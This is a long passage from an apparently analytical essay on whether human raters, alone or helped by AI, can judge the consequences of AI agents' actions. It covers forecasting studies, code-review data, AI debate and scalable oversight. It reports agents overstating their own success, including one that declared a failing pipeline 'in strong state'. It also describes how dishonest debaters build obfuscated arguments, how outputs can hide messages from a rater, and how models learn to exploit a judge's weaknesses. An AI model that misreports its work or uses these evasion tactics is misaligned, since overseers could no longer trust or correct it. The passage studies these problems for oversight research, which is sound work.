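| Fable 5 | 0.0160 | 0.0163 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0145 | 0.0178 |

The lead roughly doubles after GPT-5.1 and then hardly changes. The five newer models may not differ at all. When Vivalt sent Fable 5 the same request again on a larger set of papers, its error changed by 0.0027, more than the difference between any two of those five models here. One would expect this pattern as forecasters approach the limit of what can be predicted from a study plan, but 19 papers are too few to establish that the models have reached that limit.

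Vivalt recruited no human forecasters, so her results don't measure the gap between the models and a real rater. An economist who knows the field would probably do better than someone who always predicts the average. The questions may also be unusually easy. They come from well-documented studies, and only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions she extracted are in the main sample, mostly because she couldn't match the others to a unique result in the paper. Models tended to do better on studies with longer plans, which suggests some of their remaining error comes from missing information.

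Specialized training also improves predictions of human behavior. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a fairly small model on individual responses from past experiments. On unseen studies, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% more closely than before the training and 13% more closely than GPT-4o's.

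Models do worse when an effect depends on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The problem with the payment library is an interaction, because the library is harmful only when combined with the old database.

Models also struggle with effects that build up over time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) had groups of AI agents play games that people have played in experiments, including one in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. In the first round, eight of eleven models gave about as much as people do, but their contributions didn't decline over later rounds as people's do. Letting players pay to punish each other raises contributions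 in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. This method simulates people instead of asking for a forecast, so it may understate how well the models could predict if asked directly. But anyone who relied on such a simulation would sometimes get the direction of a policy's effect wrong.

### Laboratory results

In BrainBench, the best-known test in the natural sciences, models and neuroscientists had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) report the comparison in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, and Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* gives the scores as 81% for the models and 63% for the experts. Wen and colleagues object that the task is easy, since even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80%.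 The test is also less relevant to choosing an action than its headline suggests, because a forecaster making that choice doesn't see the true result next to a false one.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Experts wrote 405 questions based on recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, each describing the setup and asking for the outcome. Models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. All the experiments come from papers published after March 2025. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 may still have seen some of those papers in training, but that would have raised their scores, which are low anyway.

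The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. Before seeing the answer, both groups rated how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their ratings.

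This difference can matter more than the average. Suppose two forecasters are each right 20% of the time. If the first always states a 20% chance of being right, its Brier score is 0.16. If the second states a 5% chance on four fifths of the questions and an 80% chance on the rest, and is right at those rates, its score is 0.07. A rater like the second can tell when to ask for a trial run before approving anything.

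Vivalt's models estimated their own uncertainty much better. They gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from the five newer models did so 75% to 83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1 did so 65% of the time. Newer models may explain part of the improvement since SciPredict. Estimating uncertainty may also be easier in economics, because most interventions have small effects and a forecaster can learn how widely results usually vary.

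### Agents predicting their own success

An agent should have an advantage in predicting its own work, since it knows what it plans to do next. *Looking Inward* (2024) investigated whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection. It adds that a model may predict its own answers better than another model's just because the two models differ, not because it has special access to its own workings.

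Agents' stated forecasts of their own success can be very poor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for the probability that they would complete a task. Some agents predicted 77% but succeeded only 22% of the time. With that success rate, an agent that always predicted 77% would have a Brier score of 0.47, while a rater who knew nothing and always predicted 50% would score 0.25. The foresight gap would be −0.22, in the rater's favor.

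Someone who knows an agent's record can correct for a constant bias, for example by treating a predicted 77% chance of success as 22%. Correction is harder when the agent can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates tended to separate successes from failures better when made before the work than after reviewing it, even though the agents had strictly less information beforehand. The differences weren't always significant.

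*ResearchGym* (2026) suggests a reason, describing agents that commit to a method early and treat later steps as confirmation of it. In one run, an agent changed its code and, without first running a basic check, announced that its pipeline was "in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. This is a single striking case, but milder versions appeared in many other runs.

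These findings weaken the premise that greater capability brings greater foresight. A coding agent can do well by trying something, reading the error message and trying again, which requires very little prediction. The best AI forecasting systems roughly match superforecasters on world events, but this doesn't guarantee that an agent will make good forecasts about its own work.

An agent's internal activity may also contain better information than its output. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained simple predictors on the internal activity of three small models working on programming tasks. The predictors forecast success better than confidence measures based on the models' output did. A foresight gap calculated from stated forecasts could therefore be too small, and a rater with access to the internal activity could recover some of the difference.

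Machine-learning experiments are slow and expensive to run, so developers have a practical reason to make agents better at predicting results. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, built an agent that predicts which of its candidate solutions will do best and runs only the promising ones. It reached good solutions six times as fast as agents that run every candidate, and its results were 6% better. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts a program's whole output, including error messages, and runs the program only when the prediction is too uncertain. If such methods spread, agents' ability to predict consequences may catch up with their ability to act.

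### Ratings before and after the outcome

The shopping chatbot experiment described earlier shows that a rater's foresight can get worse while the agent's stays the same. When Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on immediate feedback from simulated customers, satisfaction rose steadily but true utility fell sharply. The chatbot had the full product table throughout, so only the customers' predictions got worse. The same happened with chatbots that recommended restaurants and advised on online courses.

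Giving the raters limited information about what happened after the purchase reduced the mismatch between satisfaction and utility, and full information aligned the two. In the test with real people, buyers could return the product once they learned whether it met their requirement. The regret rate was 64% with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 23% with the one trained on simulated outcomes.

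The training also affected answers unrelated to shopping. On one set of questions designed to expose false statements, the original model scored 0.41, the version trained on immediate feedback scored 0.38, and the version trained with hindsight scored 0.52.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss complicated chains of cause and effect over longer periods, possibly including the one that leads to the payment library's forced migration.

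### What happened to the code

Software companies keep a record of actions that people approved and later undid. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, a reviewer approves it, and someone merges it into the shared code. If the change causes trouble, a later one can revert it. If AI tools produced changes whose drawbacks reviewers couldn't foresee, reverts would probably be more common.

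*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests made between January 2024 and April 2026 by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, whose management had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts declined slightly.

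Meanwhile, people reviewed code less closely. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The steady revert rate is still fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since a collapse would have been hard to miss even with less human review.

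The revert rate is much weaker evidence about slow or subtle harm. Developers revert a change only after they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change rather than fix it. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes are harmful and developers catch and revert half of them. If the number of harmful changes doubles to 80 and developers catch and revert only a quarter, there are still 20 reverts per 1,000 changes. The company's figures can't rule this out, because fewer people were reading the code.

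The payment library would probably never show up as a revert. By the time the migration became necessary, six months of other work would depend on the library, so the engineers would migrate the database instead of reverting. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) counts a revert only if a later pull request with "revert" in its title refers to the original within 30 days of the merge. The rule suits a study of many repositories, but it misses problems that appear later and repairs that don't have "revert" in the title.

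He and his colleagues also looked for repairs other than reverts. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. They call this check coarse because they couldn't see whether the fix touched the same files. They also warn that developers may have used AI for safer changes, and that counting reverts and quick fixes misses defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

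## Whether checking a stated consequence is easier than predicting it

A code reviewer usually has to think of what might go wrong with a change. Once somebody names a problem, such as the migration that the payment library could force, the reviewer has the narrower task of checking it. How hard that is depends on what the agent has claimed.

Some claims rest on evidence that already exists. Suppose the agent warns that a clean-up script contains a line that deletes the shop's backups. The rater can read the line, or run the script on a copy of the server. The agent and the rater are then both nearly certain, so the checked gap is close to zero, however long the rater would have needed to find the line alone. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike makes this point about bugs, saying that people miss many of them but can judge a suspected bug much more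 easily once a language model points it out.

Other claims can be broken into steps. The agent might say that the library will force a migration in March because the shop runs version 5 of its database, the library's next release drops support for version 5, and security fixes for the current release end in March. The rater can look up each fact separately and then judge whether together they would force a migration.

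A rater can't verify a claim such as "the maintainers will lose interest in this library within two years" when it is made. The rater can form an opinion from the release history, but mostly has to decide how far to trust the agent, perhaps by looking at how its earlier forecasts of this sort turned out.

Many consequences depend partly on facts a rater can check and partly on chance. In the March example, the maintainers might extend their support at the last minute. If one in ten such schedules slips, a rater who has checked all the facts will give the migration a probability of 0.9. An agent that knows nothing further will give the same probability, so the checked gap is zero even though the outcome is still uncertain.

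Checking what the agent states doesn't reveal what it left out. Suppose it truthfully lists five benefits of the library but never mentions the migration. The rater confirms all five, is reassured, and lowers the estimated chance of a migration from 0.3 to 0.2. If 80 of 100 such proposals end in a migration, as in the first example, the rater's average Brier score worsens from 0.41 to 0.52, and the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.36.

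### Why checking can be easier

Anyone can check in a minute that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Someone who starts from 8,633 and tries the prime numbers in order needs 24 divisions to find the first factor. With primes hundreds of digits long, a computer can still do the multiplication instantly, but no known method for ordinary computers finds the factors in a reasonable time.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP questions are far harder to answer than to check, though nobody has proved it. Quick checking is guaranteed only for "yes" answers. If the question is whether a script does any damage, one destructive line proves "yes", but there may be no short proof of "no", the answer a rater hopes for before approving the script.

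Barak and Edelman apply the idea to advice from AI. They argue that because verification is easier than solving or proving, a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple verifier even if the reasoning took great effort to discover. Their example is quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover but which undergraduates now learn with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. This shows that people can follow ideas they couldn't have found. It is weaker evidence that they can judge whether a new idea is true, because physicists had tested quantum mechanics for decades before most of those students studied it.

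Barak and Edelman also describe advice that has no short explanation. A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has a good answer to every reply, and the only justification may be the whole tree of moves and replies. With 30 possible moves at each turn, looking ten moves ahead means about 590 trillion lines of play. They doubt that such strategies are much use in the real world, which is too unpredictable for elaborate branching plans.

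Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to check arguments that are too long for a person to read. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large pull request. One system defends the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. They trace the function until their disagreement narrows to one call to an outside library, and then to which version of that library the company runs. The judge looks up the version and doesn't have to understand the rest of the code.

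If an argument has a million steps and one of them is wrong, an opponent who knows where the error is can point to the half that contains it, then to half of that half, and reach the faulty step in 20 rounds. The judge then has to check only that step instead of a million.

A related idea in mathematics is the interactive proof, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that they extended the result to questions whose proofs can be exponentially long. Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano now think that with realistic debaters,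 the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources.

That is a serious restriction, because an AI system's reasoning may be compact but become very long when written in steps a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the longer version can be too long even for the AI to produce.

Debate can in principle help with omissions, because the opponent has a reason to mention what the first system left out. Barnes and Christiano's rules let a debater challenge a set of claims that are individually true but jointly misleading. The debaters then argue about which answer is better in light of everything said in that round.

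### Outputs that a smarter rater can't judge

*Informed oversight*, an article on the Arbital wiki, gives cases in which a rater can't judge an output despite being smarter than the agent that produced it. Some use one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. One such function, SHA-256, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose an output is good if SHA-256 produces it from an input beginning with 111. The agent can pick such an input and compute the string. The rater sees only 256 random-looking bits and can't tell whether the input began with 111.

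The agent can solve this problem by revealing its input, which the rater can quickly run through the function. But suppose a good output is instead any string that doesn't come from a short input beginning with 111. An honest agent can pick a string at random, but it has no quick way to prove that no forbidden input would produce it, so the rater can't distinguish it from a string that a dishonest agent made from a forbidden input. In the article's more concrete version, the agent has to produce cat pictures that contain no hidden messages.

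According to an unsigned comment under the article, these cases differ in whether a short proof can show that an output is good or only that it is bad. When only badness can be proved briefly, the rater needs some way to draw out the arguments against an action. The comment adds that rewarding the agent for disclosing those arguments creates a new problem, because an agent that also chooses the action may choose one with many arguments against it, so that it has more to disclose.

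### Flaws nobody can locate

Having an opponent argue against the action works only if the opponent can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano tested debate between people, with human judges, on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often make what they call an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

The dishonest debater can follow the recipe without knowing where the error is. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, the argument almost certainly depends on something false, but neither debater can identify it.

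One example uses a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number has factors, but not what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains one. The honest debater knows that one of those claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why the factors are hard to find. They couldn't find a similar way to discredit the physics arguments.

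Something similar could happen in the shop if the agent argues that the library is safe because each of 400 dependencies will keep working. Suppose the agent and a critic both suspect from experience that something will break, but neither knows what. If only one dependency is bad, a rater who checks 20 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If 20 are bad, the chance of finding at least one is about 65%.

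The number of flaws therefore matters as much as the length of the argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish trust in an argument only if the argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

Honest arguments can also be hard to judge. The honest physics arguments had reached 20 or 30 claims before anyone had fully expanded them, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a claim to side with the honest debater. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, it has a 74% chance of being right. At 96% per step, that chance falls to 29%, so a judge who can't distinguish 96% from 99% can't tell whether the conclusion is likely.

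### Betting against the argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest opponent no longer has to find the flaw. In their version, a prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its estimated probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong, by an amount that depends on the size of the error.

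Suppose an argument has ten parts, exactly one is broken, and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being sound. The prover picks a part and says that 90% is too low. The prover gains 0.1 if the part is sound, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is broken. On average the prover gains nothing, even though nobody has located the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can limit any dishonest prover to roughly this result, using computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can count on a reward only under the further assumptions that it can answer every subclaim correctly and that its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion.

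Their example of a stable argument concerns a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim that most studies support the drug has at most a 4% chance of failing. A chain of 30 steps that must all hold is much less stable, because the same 1% chance of error at each step gives it up to a 30% chance of failing.

The protocol rejects a correct argument if every version the prover can find is unstable. This is the safe way to fail, but raters who relied on the protocol would turn down some good proposals. An earlier version of the main theorem also had an error in its definition of stability. Three of the coauthors found and fixed it, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. The proven upper limit on the estimator's work grows very quickly with the number of subclaims. Splitting each claim into ten parts instead of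 two multiplies the limit by about 84 million, although the work needed in practice might be much less.

For forecasts, the most important assumption is that a person can correctly judge the last remaining claim. If that claim is that the maintainers won't lose interest within two years, the judge has only an opinion. Under the theorem's setup, the prover is then rewarded for agreeing with that opinion, which may turn out to be wrong.

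### Yudkowsky and Christiano on judging plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can't judge the plans of an AI system much smarter than they are. Such a system searches through options that people never consider. Its outputs also affect a world that people only partly understand, so they can't determine whether an output's consequences will be good by inspecting it. Yudkowsky says that if people could foresee every effect of a system's plan, the system would have to be much weaker than people in that domain.

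He compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) calls the claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks it doesn't fit practical experience in research and development, where verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field. He says he states most of his disagreements without argument, and he supports this one only by appeal to experience.

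The two are partly describing different ways of checking. Someone who can't design a computer chip can still time how fast it runs, and the visitor from the thirteenth century could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air. Checking is easy for researchers largely because they can usually test the finished product. A rater who has to approve a plan in advance sees only the design, and even a trial run won't show effects that take six months to appear. Christiano's experience is therefore a good guide to claims a rater can test now, but a poor guide to slow effects.

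Yudkowsky's standard is very demanding, though, because he asks whether people can work out *all* the results of a plan. A rater may do well enough by checking the few that matter most, although it is hard to know which those are.

Subtle mistakes can survive expert checking for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw, and Kempe wasn't trying to fool anyone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that agents' errors are likely to look different from human ones. If so, experience with colleagues' mistakes will help experts less in catching the agents' errors.

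This disagreement shapes researchers' wider views about AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an alignment researcher guesses that they and Christiano differ mainly because Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify.

### Experiments with critics and debaters

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by language models helped people spot flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own outputs were harder to criticize, so greater capability both helped and hindered checking.

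Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) had debaters discuss a passage that the judge couldn't read, and debate beat consultancy. Much of debate's advantage may have come from debaters passing on what the passage said, since the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave weaker judges a range of problems, including mathematics, coding and logic, without hiding the material. On these problems, debate beat consultancy by a smaller margin and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

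*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all with answers a program could check. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

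| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change in judge's score compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

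In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. The benefit came mainly from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions, and one critique helped about as much as a longer exchange. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs can support a hypothesis but not establish a law.

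If the hypothesis is right, an agent's lead over its rater can be useful, because a critic that sees no more than the judge has little to offer. But the judge also has to be able to test the critic's objection. If the critic says an input will break a program, the judge can trace what the program does on that input. The judge has no similar way to test an objection that the program's maintainers will lose interest in two years.

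*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate (p = 0.028). With a single AI adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

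The improvement is real, but people still do only slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A rater who is right 57.6% of the time and states that probability for each choice has an expected Brier score of 0.244, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5. Against an agent that knew the answers, the checked gap would still be about 0.24. Judges who were very confident after the debate were right more often, so a rater who took confidence into account could do somewhat better.

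Carro and colleagues' data don't support their further claim that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy on those questions went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that change is 1.0. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But discussion could be harmful in groups of similar judges, where those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. In diverse groups, they gave up wrong answers more often.

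Results for AI judges were mixed. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Models trained on a judge's verdicts may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which this happened, although training with a weaker judge also made models more accurate at mathematical reasoning. In another experiment, debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary AI feedback did.

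Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Elasky and colleagues summarize, provide the most direct evidence on whether checking keeps up with capability. Engels and colleagues tested weaker overseers against stronger AI systems in four games, including debate and a game about backdoors hidden in code. For a given difference in skill, overseers succeeded most often in debate. In all four games, they succeeded less often as the system they oversaw became stronger. This fits the view that the advantage an AI keeps after its predictions are checked grows with its capability, at least when the overseer doesn't improve too.

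All these experiments concerned settled facts or games that ended within the experiment. The flaws in the summaries were already there, the passages and programs had fixed contents, and the statements about mirror life were already true or false, so the researchers could score the judges at once. The results apply best to claims about existing evidence and less well to claims about effects that haven't happened yet.

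### Checking forecasts against each other

A rater can sometimes show that forecasts are wrong before the outcome is known, because probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the agent gives a 30% chance that the library will force a migration within six months, and another copy of the agent, asked separately, gives a 90% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong.

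The rater can even calculate a minimum for how much the agent has worsened its score. If the migration happens, the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.49 and 0.81, a total of 1.30. If it doesn't, they score 0.09 and 0.01, a total of 0.10. Lowering both forecasts by ten points, to 20% and 80%, would give totals of 1.28 and 0.08. The rater therefore knows on the first day that the agent's total will be at least 0.02 worse than it could have been, whatever happens.

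Similar checks work for conditional forecasts. Suppose the agent estimates a 50% chance that the shop will adopt the library, a 40% chance of a migration if it does, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a migration must then be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 25%. If the agent's direct estimate is 35%, its estimates are inconsistent. This check also covers the forecast for the option the shop will reject, which no outcome can test.

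Barnes and Christiano built a related check into their debate rules. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of that debater that the opponent can question later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. Prover-estimator debate also relies on consistency. In every round except the last, the prover wins by correctly predicting how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with its earlier ones.

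A consistent forecast can still be inaccurate. An agent that gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance passes the first test perfectly, and so does one that lies consistently. A more capable agent will probably contradict itself less often whether or not it is honest, so these checks may catch fewer bad forecasts as agents become more capable.

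## Whether AI help lets raters keep up

Running those consistency checks by hand would take hours for each proposal, so a sensible rater would give the job to another model. The rater can also ask an AI assistant for forecasts, research and criticism. The gap between the agent and the aided rater then depends on how far the assistant trails the agent, how often the two make the same mistakes, and how well the rater uses the advice.

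### An assistant one generation behind

Suppose the rater adopts the forecasts of an assistant that is always one generation older than the agent. In the earlier example, each new agent raised the estimated chance of a forced migration by five percentage points, from 10% towards the best possible answer of 30%.

| Agent's forecast | Assistant's forecast | Unaided gap (rater stays at 0.10) | Aided gap |
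|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0175 | 0.0175 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0300 | 0.0125 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.0375 | 0.0075 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.0400 | 0.0025 |

The gap between the AI and unaided raters grows with every generation, while the gap for aided raters shrinks, even though their assistant never catches up. Errors are squared, so a five-point lag adds less to the gap as both forecasts approach the best possible one.

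AI help lets raters keep up only if the assistant has the agent's information. When only the agent had the library maintainers' replies, even the best possible forecast without them scored 0.12 worse. A more capable assistant can't remove that difference unless somebody gives it the replies. The same applies to the agent's information about its own plan.

The lag also matters if the assistant has to detect the agent's wrongdoing rather than just forecast. Engels and colleagues found that overseers succeed less often against stronger systems, so a rater should expect an assistant that nobody upgrades to succeed less often as agents get stronger.

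An assistant that improves along with the agent might do better. In chess, the standard rating formula predicts results only from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points below the opponent should score about 24%, and one rated 400 points below about 9%, whether both players are beginners or grandmasters. If oversight worked like this, an assistant that stayed a fixed distance behind the agent would keep the same success rate indefinitely, but the rate would fall quickly if the distance grew.

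### Two firms

Barak and Edelman's argument that AI won't take control from humanity centers on people who have AI help. They compare AI systems that plan over the long term with people aided by short-term AI, meaning systems whose work, such as software or a bridge design, people can judge on its own merits.

They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The advisers in the first firm simulate the effects of decisions and perhaps suggest some, but they have to explain how each decision would improve something people can measure. For example, they might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI running the other firm follows a long-term strategy that has no short justification and works only if the firm sticks with it, so people would have to trust it blindly.

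Barak and Edelman expect the AI firm to have no great advantage, because they think superior reasoning helps less over long horizons. A rater with an assistant is in much the same position as the human chief executive. But Barak and Edelman are less confident about AI advisers than about AI engineers, because they see less evidence that advisers would help with high-level strategy, though they find such help plausible. A rater most needs advice about consequences. They also acknowledge that the long-term AI may use short-term tools of its own, in which case better tools help both sides.

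AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. On this view, Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect a smaller difference in skill, but don't show that it is close to zero.

The same page illustrates the disagreement with three games. Almost everyone learns to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so an assistant would add nothing. Nobody can plan a pinball's path beyond a few bounces, so an assistant wouldn't help there. In chess, people play far below the best possible level, and a player helped by a weak engine would lose to a strong engine. How large the gap between an AI and an aided rater can get therefore depends on how many of an action's consequences are as predictable as chess but too hard for the assistant to predict.

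### Building an evaluator from short steps

Christiano wants to make the evaluator stronger without needing cleverer people. He suggests treating good reasoning as a short-term task. People can supervise a model's reasoning for a short time, and developers can then run the same process for much longer to produce more powerful reasoning than any person could.

For the payment library, one short step might be to look up which databases the next release supports. Another might be to find ten similar libraries and count how many dropped an old database within a year. A person can judge each step in a few minutes. The evaluator could take thousands of such steps, covering every dependency in the shop's code, and combine the answers into a forecast that no rater would have time to make.

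This kind of AI help should work best when the agent predicts better because it uses more computation, since the evaluator can use more too. It is less promising when the agent's advantage comes from facts it learned in training. For example, if the agent expects trouble because of something in the tone of the release notes, there may be no series of short steps that leads to the same expectation.

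Christiano's main hope for security is an overseer that is smarter than the agent and can see something of how it thinks. But he adds that an overseer who starts out better informed can lose that lead once the agent does its own thinking. Suppose the evaluator and the agent begin with the same codebase, and the agent then spends three days testing combinations of dependencies. The evaluator won't know what the agent learned from those tests unless it has followed the agent's work or done similar work itself.

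A reader of Christiano's essay raises another problem. Training favors whatever earns high reward, so it could produce a line of thought that triggers a flaw in the evaluator, even if the agent isn't trying to attack anything. Another reader replies that developers could inspect the model throughout training and go back to an earlier version when they find such a flaw developing. That would still require an evaluator that isn't too easy to fool.

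### Trials with AI assistants

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether current AI assistants help ordinary people forecast. In November 2023, they asked 991 people to predict six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the number of commercial flights in operation and the dollar-ruble exchange rate.

One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a much weaker model that gave no forecasts. After adjusting for the different scales of the questions, the average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecaster assistant and 0.64 with the overconfident one. Both assistants helped, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

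The biased assistant's success is strange, because its own forecasts were worse than the careful assistant's on all six questions. For example, the careful assistant's forecast of the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea was 20% too high, and the biased assistant's was 471% too high.

A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, seems to explain much of this result. Some people may have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, and the biased assistant's much higher numbers brought its users closer to the correct answer. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced the average error by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

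Even a misleading assistant therefore helped participants more than one that gave no forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty makes people deliberate more. Many participants may also have known so little about these subjects that a poor estimate was better than their own.

The biased assistant made individuals more accurate on average, but it made their group's median forecast much less accurate when the Bitcoin question was left out. Without that question, the median's error was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the careful assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. The biased assistant probably pushed many people in the same direction, and taking a median can't remove an error that most of them share. With the Bitcoin question included, though, the biased assistant's group had the best median, so six questions are too few to rely on.

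The trial doesn't measure the gap between aided people and the assistants alone, because it compares their forecasts on different scales. It also had no group without AI. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their assistants could in principle have been worse than no assistant, although they think this unlikely.

#### Same questions, with and without help

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) scored unaided people, people aided by AI, and models on the same set of questions. Her pilot used 30 contracts from the prediction market Polymarket. People worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecasts on ten of the questions.

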